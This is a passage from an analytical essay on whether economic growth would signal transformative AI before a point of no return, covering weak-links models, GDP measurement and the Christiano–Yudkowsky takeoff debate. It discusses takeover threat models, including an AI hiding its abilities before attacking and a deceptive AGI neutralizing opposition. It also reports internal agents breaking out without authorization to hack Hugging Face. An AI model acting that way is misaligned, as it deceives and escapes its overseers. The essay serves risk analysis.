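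Jones and Tonetti also tried three assumptions about the distant future. In one, machines eventually do everything and growth explodes. In another, 3 percent of tasks always need people, and growth eventually falls to the slow rate at which people improve. In the third, people's share of tasks shrinks toward zero but never reaches it. When automation follows its historical pattern, the three growth paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years. If their model is right, people will be able to learn almost nothing from growth figures for decades about which of these futures they are in.

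### How soon the weak links could go

The main dispute about these results is when AI will be able to do the remaining tasks. The blog Bayesian Investor predicts annual growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, based on a forecast that robots will be able to do general physical work about as well as people around the end of this decade. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that seems likely to need people for several decades, such as rewiring a renovated building or helping a patient with dementia through a confused night. Bayesian Investor predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of those tasks growth depends on. Energy and other physical limits might then restrain growth, but the shortage of human labor would not.

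The blog also argues that Jones and Tonetti's data couldn't have captured the effects of modern AI. Their industry figures mostly end in 2017 and their private business figures in 2023. This is a fair criticism. Even in their fastest case, automation starts at about 4 percent of the remaining human tasks a year. At that rate, automating half of them would take 17 years, so the simulations don't test a world in which many AI skills arrive within a year or two. But Bayesian Investor's date for capable robots is also only a forecast. Jones points to self-driving cars, which are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defense research agency, held a desert race for driverless vehicles in 2005.

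Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects to the structure of the model instead. The model treats all ideas as one stock that improves every machine, so researchers can't concentrate on the tasks that are holding output back, even though in reality they would have strong financial reasons to do so. The model also has no separate process by which AI improves AI, and no digital workers that companies could add by buying more chips. Coey suggests ways to include each of these but acknowledges that building them into the model would be much harder.

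Davidson has done some of that work, since his simulation included AI that speeds up AI research. But his simulation and Jones and Tonetti's both need assumptions about when AI will automate the last important tasks, so neither settles that question. The formula for weak links likewise takes the dates of automation as inputs and calculates growth rates from them.

Jones thinks AI will eventually change the world much more than the internet did, and he warns that weak links may delay the benefits of AI without delaying the harms.

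### From a working system to a changed business

The arithmetic so far assumes that firms use AI as soon as it works. An AI system that succeeds half the time is useful for some purposes, such as drafting code that a programmer will test, but useless for many others. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that raising METR's required success rate from 50 to 80 percent cut the time horizon of the best model at the time from an hour to about 15 minutes, and that real work often requires a success rate of 95 percent or more.

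On METR's usual curve for software tasks, a model with a 27-hour time horizon would succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person a little over five hours, but would reach 99 percent only on tasks that take about eight minutes. At the pace METR reported in November 2026, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 50 to 99 percent would take a little over two years. Ho cautions that there is too little data to trust the curve at such high success rates. People aren't perfectly reliable either, and completed only about half of the hour-long tasks in METR's tests, although some lacked the expertise or gave up early.

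Missing context causes further delay. Ho looked at emails from colleagues and strangers and asked why AI hadn't written them. AI could easily have produced the text, but it lacked context, such as what the sender had said in an earlier conversation or which opportunities the sender cared about. Supplying that context might mean recording people's conversations at work, which raises privacy problems that a better model doesn't solve.

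Early systems can also be too expensive for most employers. If an agent does a $400-a-day job for $4,000 a day and its cost halves every six months, it will take about 20 months to become as cheap as the worker. Replacing the worker at that point saves nothing, but six months later the agent costs half as much as the worker and saves the employer $200 a day. Jones and Tonetti derive the general result that when machines improve smoothly, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity, and the gain comes afterwards as the machines keep improving.

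Some technologies are of little use until businesses reorganize around them. A steam-powered factory had one engine turning a central shaft, and the machines had to stand where the shaft could drive them. Electric motors could go anywhere, but owners had to redesign the factory to benefit, as survival8 (2026) recounts in a write-up of one of Jones's talks. Jones says that electricity and computers each took about 50 years to change the economy. AI could be quicker, since companies can buy it over the internet and it can do some of the reorganizing. The most useful systems might fit into existing jobs without reorganization. But a lag a fifth as long as electricity's would still be ten years, more than three times the lag in the earlier arrival-gap example.

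Reorganizing can also make productivity look worse before it looks better, a pattern economists call the *productivity J-curve*. Suppose a firm with 100 workers assigns five of them to collect data and redesign procedures for AI. It sells about 5 percent less, but its payroll is the same, so its measured productivity falls. The new procedures are a valuable investment, but most of their value doesn't appear in the statistics until they help the firm sell more. If many firms made such investments at once, as they might during a rapid change, national productivity could look disappointing just as AI was becoming more important.

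Regulation affects some uses of AI far more than others. A company generally needs permission to run driverless taxis or sell a medical device, but not to let AI write its internal software. AI developers can often use a new system for their own research before they offer it to anyone else. Regulation may therefore delay economic growth from AI by years while hardly slowing AI research.

### What GDP misses

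Even when businesses use AI widely, growth figures may understate the change. Statisticians calculate real GDP growth roughly by weighting each product's output growth by that product's share of spending. If AI services account for 10 percent of spending and their output grows by 50 percent a year, they add five percentage points to growth.

If the price of AI services falls to a hundredth of what it was, relative to other prices, an elasticity of one half means that people buy ten times as much AI relative to other things but spend only a tenth as much on it. AI's share of spending then falls from 10 percent to about 1 percent. If AI output keeps growing by 50 percent a year after that, it adds only about half a percentage point to annual GDP growth, so AI can contribute much less to growth even as it becomes more abundant.

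Statisticians are right to give little weight in GDP to things that are almost free, because having a little more of them isn't worth much to the buyer. But this makes GDP insensitive to how capable AI is. If AI makes people ten times as productive at half of all tasks, the formula for weak links gives an 82 percent rise in output. If it makes them ten thousand times as productive at the same tasks, output rises by just under 100 percent. Output is only about 10 percent higher with the second AI than with the first, even though the second might be far more dangerous.

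GDP also leaves out most benefits that nobody pays for. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a lease instead of paying a lawyer may be just as well off and may spend the savings on something else, but the free advice adds nothing to GDP. People who get advice they could never have afforded are better off, but GDP doesn't count that gain either.

The gap is a particular problem for AI research, one of the most strategically relevant skills. National accounts generally value research that a company does for its own use at what it cost. If agents using $50 million of computing did work that would have cost $1 billion with human researchers, the accounts would record roughly $50 million of research. So an AI company could automate most of its own research with almost no direct effect on GDP. GDP would rise later if the research led to products that people bought.

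### The record for 2025 and 2026

US GDP grew at a strong annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2 percent in the second, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Labor productivity, or output per hour of work, rose at an annual rate of 4.9 percent, the fastest since 2020, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). Both growth rates look much more ordinary over longer periods.

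| Measure | Recent figure | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| US GDP, third quarter of 2026, annual rate | 4.3% | 3.1% average since 1947 |
| US productivity, year to third quarter of 2026 | 2.4% | 2.2% a year since 1947 |
| US productivity, a year since late 2019 | 2.3% | 1.5% a year, 2007 to 2019 |
| World output, forecast for 2026 | 3.1% | 3.5% in 2025 |

One quarter of strong GDP growth is weak evidence that AI is accelerating the economy. GDP grew only 0.2 percent in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026). Statisticians also revise their estimates. Their first estimates for the third quarter of 2026 were 3.4 percent for GDP growth and 3.6 percent for productivity growth. An AI-driven acceleration of one percentage point would have been hard to distinguish from the revisions.

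Productivity has grown faster since 2019 than in the previous decade, and AI may be part of the reason. But this period began three years before ChatGPT was released and includes a pandemic, so AI can't explain all of it. Productivity grew 2.4 percent in the latest year, compared with 1.5 percent a year from 2007 to 2019. If AI caused the whole difference, the effect would be about the same as making 0.9 percent of tasks infinitely productive in a year. That would be a large effect for one technology, but far from a takeoff. Growth is also well below Jones and Tonetti's fastest case, in which income per person would already be growing by more than 4 percent a year.

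Payrolls grew by an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter. Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026) suggests that higher productivity could explain why hiring was slow while the economy grew quickly. Workers' share of output fell to 52.7 percent, the lowest since BLS's records began in 1947. In Jones and Tonetti's model, labor's share falls when more tasks are automated and rises when machines improve at tasks that are already automated. The fall is therefore consistent with faster automation, although labor's share was already falling long before modern AI.

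World output shows even less sign of an acceleration. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) forecast in October that growth would slow to 3.1 percent in 2026 and recover to 3.4 percent in 2027, according to the Chinese news report *IMF：全球经济增速较去年下调至3.1%，通胀风险重燃* (后, 2026). Conflict in the Middle East had raised energy and food prices, while investment in AI had supported demand. A war could easily hide a moderate boost from AI, which is another problem with using world growth as a signal.

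Adoption is still limited. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau survey figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026), though the share is above 60 percent among computing and publishing firms. Using AI also doesn't guarantee higher profits. In *The state of AI in 2026*, published in August, McKinsey found that 37 percent of the companies it surveyed reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same as before. Some of the rest may still be using AI well, but paying for reorganization that will help later or passing their savings on to customers. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that AI's effect on the economy is keeping up with its skills. The best agent already matches or beats professionals on about two-fifths of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index.

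So far, the clearest effect of AI on GDP has come from building it. Data centers count as investment when companies build them, whether or not the AI inside ever does anything useful. But GDP includes only what a country produces, so statisticians subtract imports. If a $100 billion data center contains $60 billion of imported chips and other equipment, building it adds only $40 billion to US GDP directly. Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026) says that AI investment was contributing a lot to growth, but that its net contribution was more modest because so much of the equipment was imported. World GDP still includes that equipment, because it counts toward the GDP of the countries that export it. South Korea, for example, is benefiting from the demand for its semiconductors.

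The IMF describes AI investment as a boost to demand and says it is not yet clear whether AI will also raise productivity in the long run. It also warns that investors might change their minds about AI's profits and cut spending sharply. Growth could then fall even as AI systems kept improving.

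## If the skills arrive together

In Kokotajlo's account, AI skills arrive together, so AI is at first useless, then does everything badly and expensively, and finally does everything well and cheaply. Economic growth would then pick up too late to serve as a warning.

The three stages support that conclusion only if the middle stage is shorter than the deployment lag. AI that does everything badly is still worth buying for some purposes, and if it stayed that way for 15 years, businesses would have plenty of time to adopt it. In the arrival-gap model, closely spaced skills get through the middle stage in four months if capability rises by 15 points a year. With the same spacing, they take five years if capability rises by one point a year, which is longer than the model's three-year lag.

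### How long the middle stage could last

If AI skills arrived together but improved slowly, the effect would be hard to miss in economic data, because AI would affect nearly every kind of work at once. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models something close to this. In its extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth rises to 15 percent a year, workers receive 45 percent of all income instead of 60, and almost a fifth of cognitive workers are out of work. At that growth rate, output doubles in about five years, which is still slightly slower than a four-year doubling. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030, less than the latest revision to a single quarter's US growth.

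Several forecasters expect the middle stage to be much shorter than that. Cotra told the podcast host Wiblin that AI might go from automating AI research to being a superintelligence too powerful to control in perhaps a year or less. Astral Codex Ten describes an older forecast by Davidson in which takeoff lasts three years and AI becomes significantly superhuman within another year.

Economists tend to expect a long lag. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) agree with technologists that AI's capabilities are already exploding. But they consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and think 4 or 5 percent is a more reasonable guess. If they are right about the lag and Cotra is right about the capabilities, Kokotajlo's missing premise holds easily.

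The lag may shrink as AI improves. Christiano thinks current AI is slow to deploy, powerful AI will be fast to deploy, and the AI in between will fall somewhere between the two. For example, a very capable system could learn a company's procedures by itself and need less help from consultants. The middle stage would then have to be shorter than the lag for middle-stage AI, and nobody has measured that lag.

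The premise could also hold because better systems keep overtaking the ones that businesses are installing. Kokotajlo calls one such scenario an R&D tool "sonic boom." In it, AI research tools improve each other so quickly that several better generations exist by the time the first tools able to lift growth above 3 percent have done so. At least one of those generations can quickly bring about the point of no return.

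Even a long middle stage wouldn't guarantee a warning, since AI could be too expensive to affect output much. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* describes another scenario, in which a government and a leading technology company take over the country's main computing centers and build a human-level AGI. At $10,000 per hour of thought, the AGI is far too expensive for ordinary jobs, but it is clever enough to neutralize the people who would have opposed it. Growth picks up only after costs fall. Because computing is scarce and some restrictions on the AGI remain, output doubles over four years before it doubles in one. This would count as a slow takeoff under Christiano's test, even though the boom comes after the point of no return.

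### Christiano's case for growth first

Christiano's main claim in *Takeoff Speeds* is that very powerful AI will exist before incredibly powerful AI. The first might produce annual economic growth of 50 percent and the second 100 percent, and he thought they would probably arrive years apart, rather than months or decades.

The argument still holds if the skills arrive together. AI that is slightly worse at everything should still be very valuable, so investors have a strong reason to build it as soon as they can. Suppose somebody can raise a certain amount of money to train an AI able to take over the world. Christiano argued that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth raising half as much to train one that could transform the world but not take it over, because its owners would have had six months of enormous profits. He applied the same reasoning to AI that improves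 itself, arguing that some system will be mediocre at this before any system is great at it.

Christiano later suggested using AI revenue to compare the two views. He expects general AI systems to earn tens of trillions of dollars a year before growth becomes explosive. People who expect a fast takeoff might put that figure anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion. If they consider each tenfold step in that range equally likely, AI revenue would reach $100 billion a year in a third of their scenarios and nearly all of his. Reaching that level should therefore triple the odds of a slow takeoff.

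One critic objected that nobody had made that prediction. Someone can believe that a new kind of AI will cause a fast takeoff and also expect today's kind to earn a lot of money first. This is a fair objection to the particular range, but Christiano's general approach is sound. Anyone who thinks AI will have little economic effect before it becomes dangerous must become less confident as that effect grows.

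### Yudkowsky and Bensinger's replies

In 2021, Yudkowsky went through *Takeoff Speeds* line by line and then debated it with its author, Christiano. The published transcript shows that they pictured the years before superintelligence differently. Yudkowsky mainly expected growth to stay at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly killed everyone, with no period of extreme growth before or after.

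He thought much of the deployment lag came from regulation and bureaucracy, which better AI wouldn't remove. He argued that governments could already double output by allowing open borders and more house building, but both are illegal, and "so will be AIs building houses." Flawless translation software wouldn't remove the legal barriers to trade and migration. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly get it to patients any sooner.

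These barriers would last until an AI could get around them, perhaps by manipulating officials or acting without permission. But an AI able to do that would already be extremely dangerous. On this view, the lag for economic growth stays long until AI is powerful enough to bring about the point of no return, so growth can't pick up before then.

The argument about regulation is a good one for housing, medicine and transport, but weaker for software and office work, which are much less regulated. Governments also differ, and an industry that one country blocks may grow in another. If AI could do nearly all cognitive work, growth could rise a great deal even with no new housing. Regulation is therefore more likely to shrink the early boom than to eliminate it.

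Yudkowsky also argued that slightly worse technology can have much smaller effects. A year before Bitcoin, no cryptocurrency had 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. In a nuclear reactor, neutrons released by fission cause more fission. If each generation of neutrons is 0.999 times as large as the last, the reaction dies out, but at 1.001 times, it keeps growing. Likewise, AI that is great at improving itself might come only a month after AI that is mediocre at it.

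The chain reaction shows that gradual improvement in AI doesn't by itself imply a long middle stage, but it doesn't show that the stage will be short. A reaction that grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation is fast only because neutron generations are extremely short. If each round of AI improvement takes months of training and experiments, growth just above the threshold could be slow.

An AI might also hide what it can do. Astral Codex Ten describes a hypothetical AI whose IQ is 200 and doubles every six months, and which expects to need an IQ of 800 to build a weapon that would destroy humanity. Its best strategy is to pretend to be less intelligent for a year, during which growth would be lower than expected, and then attack. This scenario is somewhat more plausible if skills arrive together. If people know that they do, an AI that shows it is brilliant at engineering also reveals that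 it is probably brilliant at strategy, so it has a reason to hide both.

Rob Bensinger, explaining Yudkowsky's position, argued that a four-year doubling before the first one-year doubling requires too many things to go right:

- It must be technically possible to build AI that can double the economy before AI that can end the world.
- That AI must not speed up research enough to produce superintelligence within four years.
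- Nobody must reach superintelligence within four years by another route.
- Developers must choose to build the economically useful AI.
- Businesses must use it widely and well.
- Regulators must let them.

If the six conditions were independent and each had an 80 percent chance of holding, all six would hold only 26 percent of the time. But they aren't independent. For example, most of them become much more likely if superintelligence is decades away. The conditions about businesses and regulators can also be met in many ways, because they depend on the choices of thousands of companies and dozens of governments. The conditions about timing are harder to meet, because a single fast project could break them for everyone.

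Bensinger's list also requires output to double within a year at some point. If AI kills everyone while growth is still 5 percent, that doubling never happens, and the takeoff is neither slow nor fast by Christiano's test. Yudkowsky was willing to count an AI consuming the solar system as a one-year doubling, which would make the takeoff fast. He also imagined a way for Christiano to win, though he said everyone would still die. Language models might persuade voters in a few rich countries to accept open borders and new housing, which would double world output over four years, and real AGI might take the whole four years after that to arrive.

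### When output first doubles in a year

Simple arithmetic shows how fast AI would have to grow to fail Christiano's test. In a reply to *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, he treated AI as a perfect substitute for people, so that total output is human output plus AI output. Suppose human output grows 3 percent a year while AI output is multiplied by *k*. Call human output 1 and AI output *a* at the start of the first year in which total output doubles. Then

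1.03 + k × a = 2 × (1 + a), so a = 0.97 / (k − 2)

If AI output triples every year, *a* is 0.97, so AI produces nearly as much as people do when the doubling year begins, and total output is 1.97. Four years earlier, human output was 0.89 and AI output was 0.01, for a total of 0.90. Output therefore grew 2.2-fold in the four years before the doubling year, and the takeoff counts as slow.

If AI output grows tenfold every year, *a* is only 0.12. Total output has grown just 1.26-fold in four years, from 0.89 to 1.12, so the takeoff counts as fast. If *k* is 2 or less, total output never doubles within a year.

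| AI output is multiplied each year by | Growth four years before the doubling year | Three years before | Two years before | One year before | Growth over the four years | Takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 10% | 23% | 52% | 2.2-fold | Slow |
| 5 | 3% | 4% | 8% | 28% | 1.5-fold | Fast |
| 10 | 3% | 3% | 4% | 14% | 1.26-fold | Fast |

The crossover is near *k* = 3.2, but growth doesn't change abruptly there. Output grows 2.1-fold over the four years when *k* is 3.1 and 1.9-fold when it is 3.4, a difference that people living through the takeoffs would hardly notice. Even the tenfold case includes a year of 14 percent growth, which would astonish economists, but the doubling year would begin before statisticians had published the figure.

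It wasn't clear that AI output was below the crossover. When Christiano wrote his reply, he thought the economic output of general AI systems was more than tripling each year. He expected that growth to slow, partly because investment couldn't keep rising so fast once companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars, and partly because AI research also depends on computers and large training runs, so doubling the number of researchers, human or AI, doesn't double progress.

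Other forces would push *k* up. If half of all AI work went into improving AI, progress would start to accelerate when AI could do the work of millions of people rather than billions, because few people do AI research. A few million workers are about a tenth of a percent of the world's labor force, far too few to show up in world output. Christiano thought the takeoff would be slow under some reasonable ways of valuing AI research and fast under others.

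### If AI and people are imperfect substitutes

People and AI usually accomplish more together than the sum of what each could do alone. Economists call this complementarity, and it makes the early effects of AI larger. To see how much it matters, replace the simple sum with an elasticity of substitution of 2:

output = (√human work + √AI work)²

Under this formula, a small amount of AI work raises output much more than it would if it were a perfect substitute, but each further increase adds less. When AI work grows tenfold a year, output grows 1.7-fold, rather than 1.26-fold, in the four years before it first doubles within a single year. The takeoff still counts as fast, but the crossover rises from about 3.2 to about 6.6.

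Christiano thought even modest complementarity was important. One source of it is that AI is good at short tasks while people are still better at long ones, and he guessed there was a 30 percent chance that this alone would make the takeoff clearly slow. A commenter replied that complementarity would be low enough to ignore in practice. The evidence on weak links favors Christiano as long as people remain essential to some of the work.

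But that period could be very short if AI becomes able to do everything at about the same time, because it would stop needing people for the long tasks soon after it became good at the short ones. Suppose AI output triples every year until it reaches 1 percent of human output, then grows tenfold a year because AI no longer needs help. The four years before the doubling year would look almost the same as the tenfold row of the table. Complementarity makes a slow takeoff more likely only while it lasts, so it is a stronger reason to treat growth as a warning sign if the skills arrive at different times.

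### Precedents for a fast doubling

AI Impacts found two fast doublings in historical estimates of output, and the older one depends on extrapolation. Output doubled in the 6,000 years between 10,000 and 4000 BC, and the previous doubling would have taken about 45,000 years at the growth rate just before that period. For the takeoff to count as slow, the previous doubling would have had to take no more than 24,000 years, four times as long as the one that followed.

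The 300 years after 1300 AD nearly qualify, because world output doubled in that time but had not doubled in the 1,200 years before. They don't qualify because output had doubled within the 1,200 years that ended in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the later growth was probably recovery.

Christiano had chosen a four-to-one ratio partly because he thought a takeoff that failed the test would be more abrupt than anything in history. When he learned of the search in 2021, he conceded that he had probably been wrong, although he was skeptical of the figures for ancient times. He now thought a fast takeoff might resemble the agricultural revolution sped up 10,000 times.

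People often compare AI to the agricultural and industrial revolutions. The agricultural revolution was probably fast by this test and the industrial revolution was not, but two cases are too few to give a useful probability. The search does weaken the claim that a fast takeoff would be unprecedented. It helps little with the deployment lag, because early farmers had no statistics and no regulators who could delay them.

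### What the disputants expect

In 2021, Christiano put the chance of a fast takeoff by his doubling test at about 30 percent, and the chance of something as abrupt as Yudkowsky imagined at 10 to 20 percent. Kokotajlo put the chance of a fast takeoff at 70 percent in the everyday sense and about 85 percent by the doubling test. Christiano later raised his 30 percent estimate to 40 or 50 percent, but placed nearly all of that probability close to the boundary between slow and fast. He also lowered the chance of an extremely abrupt takeoff to less than 10 percent.

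Both of them now think superintelligence could be very close. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel 2026), Christiano gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers don't slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover in that year was closer to 10 percent than to 1 percent. The podcast also covered why growth in AI revenue was slowing even though METR had reported faster progress, which is the opposite of what a gradual boom should look like. In *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes Christiano's view as a 50 percent chance of disaster if developers press ahead as fast as they can.

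Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI researcher. Kokotajlo gave a more than 50 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Erdil gave about 20 percent. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would leave much more time for economic growth to respond.

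If the short forecasts are right, there is hardly any time left for a slow takeoff. If the first one-year doubling of world output begins in January 2029, the takeoff counts as slow only if output doubles between the end of 2024 and the end of 2028. Output grew 3.5 percent in 2025, and the IMF expects 3.1 percent for 2026, so it would have to grow by about 37 percent in 2027 and again in 2028. Christiano's argument that growth would speed up first may have been reasonable when he expected transformative AI in the 2030s, but in the third of cases where superintelligence arrives within a year, growth has at most a year to pick up beforehand.

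The doubling could come later, because even a superintelligence would need time to build factories and robots. World output might then double over four years before it doubled in one, as Christiano predicted in 2018. But if superintelligence can take control before it builds the factories, the four-year doubling would come too late to serve as a warning, even if Christiano was right about takeoff speed.

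### When growth would warn

Capable AI would not show up in the growth figures if it went straight from the laboratory to the point of no return. That could happen if the stage in between lasted only a few months, if regulators blocked the most valuable uses, or if the AI hid its abilities. Christiano thinks that even an AI trained entirely inside a data center could be so capable that people would have little chance of controlling it, and such an AI could reach that point without ever being used commercially.

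Growth would be late but visible if the middle stage was about as long as the lag, or if AI was too expensive for most jobs. In another of Kokotajlo's scenarios, businesses need several years to deploy profitable AI, while a deceptive AGI needs much less time to neutralize its opposition. Growth rises from 3 percent to 300 percent after the point of no return, with no period at 30 percent in between. People are very worried before then because they have seen profitable AI products, rapid research progress and smaller failures that served as warnings. Kokotajlo considers this a slow takeoff in the sense that matters, even though growth figures were not among the reasons people worried.

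Growth gives a useful warning only if the middle stage outlasts the lag by enough time for governments to act, and if the danger depends on AI being a substantial part of the economy. In the perfect-substitute model, if *k* is 3, AI accounts for about 8 percent of output by the end of the first year in which growth reaches 9 percent, and for half of output 2.2 years later. If *k* is 10, it accounts for about 6 percent by the end of that year and reaches half 1.2 years later. If AI had to run half the economy before people lost control, growth would give a year or two of warning. If it could take control when it produced 1 percent of output, annual growth at that point would still be only 3 or 4 percent.

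If the skills arrive together, the second possibility becomes more likely. An AI good enough to run much of the economy would also be good at hacking, persuasion and strategy. A few thousand copies might be enough to use those skills against people, whereas doubling world output would take the equivalent of billions of workers. A long middle stage helps only if AI remains too weak to take control during most of it.

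Governments could deliberately lengthen the middle stage. Kokotajlo's team has proposed *AI 2040: Plan A*, under which the United States and China would agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the plan would replace the race with roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development. Superintelligence would arrive in 2040, but by the mid-2030s only 8 percent of Americans would still be in paid work. Growth would pick up years before superintelligence, because slowing AI progress would give businesses time to use the AI that already existed.

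## If the skills arrive apart

Kokotajlo argues that if AI skills become useful at widely separated times, we shouldn't rely on economic growth because nobody could know the order in advance. But there are reasons to expect some orders more than others. Some skills are powerful on their own, while others are powerful only in combination. Some are worth using at almost any price, and AI research could make all the others arrive sooner.

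### Growth needs most of the links, harm may need one

Jones's 2026 essay on AI and the economy gives a general reason to expect danger before faster growth. Growth can't speed up much until machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links, but damaging just one link can do great harm. In Jones's example, a bad actor could use an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology lab.

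Suppose an economy consists of 20 equally important tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of one half. Making one task a hundred times more productive raises total output by about 5 percent, and the gain can never be much more than that, however good AI gets at that one task. Making the same task a hundred times less productive cuts total output by 83 percent. A loss that large could only last a short time, since people would leave other work to repair the damage, and few attacks would be so thorough.

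In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones imagines someone using a future chatbot to design a virus that is deadlier than Ebola and causes no symptoms for three months. Nuclear weapons are manageable because they are rare, and he asks what would happen if everyone had them.

This argument is convincing about harm but less so about the point of no return. A country whose payment system fails for a week suffers badly but can still regulate AI. It would lose that ability only if people couldn't undo the damage or couldn't remove the AI, and either may require several skills at once.

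Defenders will have AI too. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think attack and defense could keep pace in largely digital fields such as computer security. They are more worried about biology. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but viruses spread by themselves, while people have to manufacture vaccines, distribute them and give them to each person.

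They also describe a real case of AI agents using one strong skill to exploit a weak link. OpenAI gave roughly 1,200 of its internal agents hacking exercises that each was supposed to complete alone. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without authorization, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to obtain private information. OpenAI and outside researchers then investigated, so people could still respond. But this happened in a year when the IMF expected world growth to slow.

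### Six ways the danger could come first

Kokotajlo brainstormed scenarios in which the point of no return comes before growth picks up. They involve six main mechanisms, and each depends on a premise that may be false.

| Mechanism | What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Political or military takeover | AI gains control of the governments or armies that matter | The necessary skills are easier to develop than those that speed up a whole economy, or take effect sooner |
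| Neutralized opposition | AI persuades the authorities to ignore people who want more safeguards | The opposition is weak and officials are already inclined to ignore it |
| Hoarded technology | Rival powers keep their best AI off the market | Secrecy is worth more to them than sales |
| Degraded public reasoning | Persuasion tools leave society unable to deal with AI risk | Persuasion improves faster than people's defenses against it |
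| Cheap means of catastrophe | A person or an AI causes a disaster by accident or on purpose | Destruction is easier or quicker than economic growth, and the tools spread |
| Runaway research tools | Much better AI exists before businesses have deployed the first useful kind | AI research speeds up faster than deployment does |

One argument that a takeover could come early is that AI too expensive for ordinary jobs may still be worth using in politics. A single brilliant system costing $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, could be the power behind a political faction, and many governments and companies could afford it.

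Takeovers can also be quick. Hernán Cortés conquered Mexico in two years, and designing new robots, building the factories and displacing established firms could easily take longer. Kokotajlo admits that wars are often slower. He also gives no direct evidence that politics or war will be easier for AI than ordinary work, and points out only that skills have arrived in a surprising order before.

The premise that opposition would be weak is less plausible now than it was in 2020, because an unsafe AI would have far more people to discredit. In 2020, Kokotajlo described the people standing in its way as "a tiny group of researchers and weirdos." Chan and colleagues now urge governments to prepare ways to constrain an intelligence explosion, and the group includes staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft as well as the deep learning pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

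It might not need to discredit them, though, because it could simply assure officials that the existing safeguards work, which many important people would already be saying. The AI also doesn't need aims of its own, since a company that dismissed the risks could use its latest AI to win the argument.

The owners of an AI that could speed up growth might keep it to themselves, regardless of the order in which its skills arrived. Private companies would struggle to do this for long, because they need customers to pay for their chips, but a government could pay for secrecy out of taxes. A milder form of hoarding is already normal. Chan and colleagues say that developers first use new research systems internally, and that they could automate a substantial part of AI research without outsiders seeing it.

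Kokotajlo claimed that dozens of actors could already cause an existential catastrophe, while none could accelerate world growth. He didn't say who they were, and the count depends heavily on what would qualify. But some attacks clearly need less skill than they used to. Schneier on Security's *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026) reports that in 1998 seven members of the hacker group L0pht told the US Congress that they could take down the internet in 30 minutes. They were partly boasting, but such attacks took real expertise. Later, people with very little expertise could use tools that others had written. Now most AI systems, not just the best ones, can carry out cyberattacks automatically. This greatly increases the number of possible attackers, although very few cyberattacks come close to a global catastrophe.

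Kokotajlo argues that having so many scenarios makes it more likely that at least one will happen. If the six were independent and each had a 10 percent chance, the chance of at least one would be 47 percent. But they are far from independent, because several of them fail if governments react quickly and competently. Someone who brainstormed ways for growth to come first could also produce a long list. His scenarios are a good answer to anyone who is sure that growth will come first, but they don't show that it probably won't.

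### AI that speeds up AI research

The scenario with runaway research tools matters most, because companies are trying to build those tools and success would affect how soon every other skill arrives. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. In its view, an AI that could design its own successor without help doesn't exist yet and isn't inevitable, but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

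The feedback loop starts when AI takes over research tasks, which is like hiring more and faster researchers. This larger workforce then builds better AI, which enlarges the workforce again. Chan and colleagues focus on software because a company can use better software almost immediately, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

If AI matched expert researchers and cost no more to run than it does now, OpenAI alone could run the equivalent of about 20 million of them, by one estimate. The estimate assumes that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and that a model uses about 500,000 tokens on research that would take a person a working day. The true number of researchers could be ten times higher or lower, but leading AI companies currently employ only thousands.

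More researchers don't guarantee faster progress, because the easiest ideas go first. Let *A* be the quality of AI software. Once AI does all the research, the amount of research labor rises in proportion to *A*, and in the standard model

growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ − β)

Here λ measures how much extra researchers help, given that some will duplicate each other's work, and β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. Researchers usually report the ratio λ/β, called the *returns to research effort*, which is roughly how many times software quality doubles when total research effort doubles. Each improvement makes the next one come faster if the ratio is above 1, and progress fades if it is below 1.

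Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging over the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of software quality takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress becomes ten times faster than it is now within about 17 months.

These estimates are uncertain, and for two of the three areas the plausible range includes values below 1. They also come from years when companies were rapidly adding computing power, so some of the gains attributed to researchers may have come from the extra chips. On the other hand, most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including those would raise the ratio.

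### What could stop the loop

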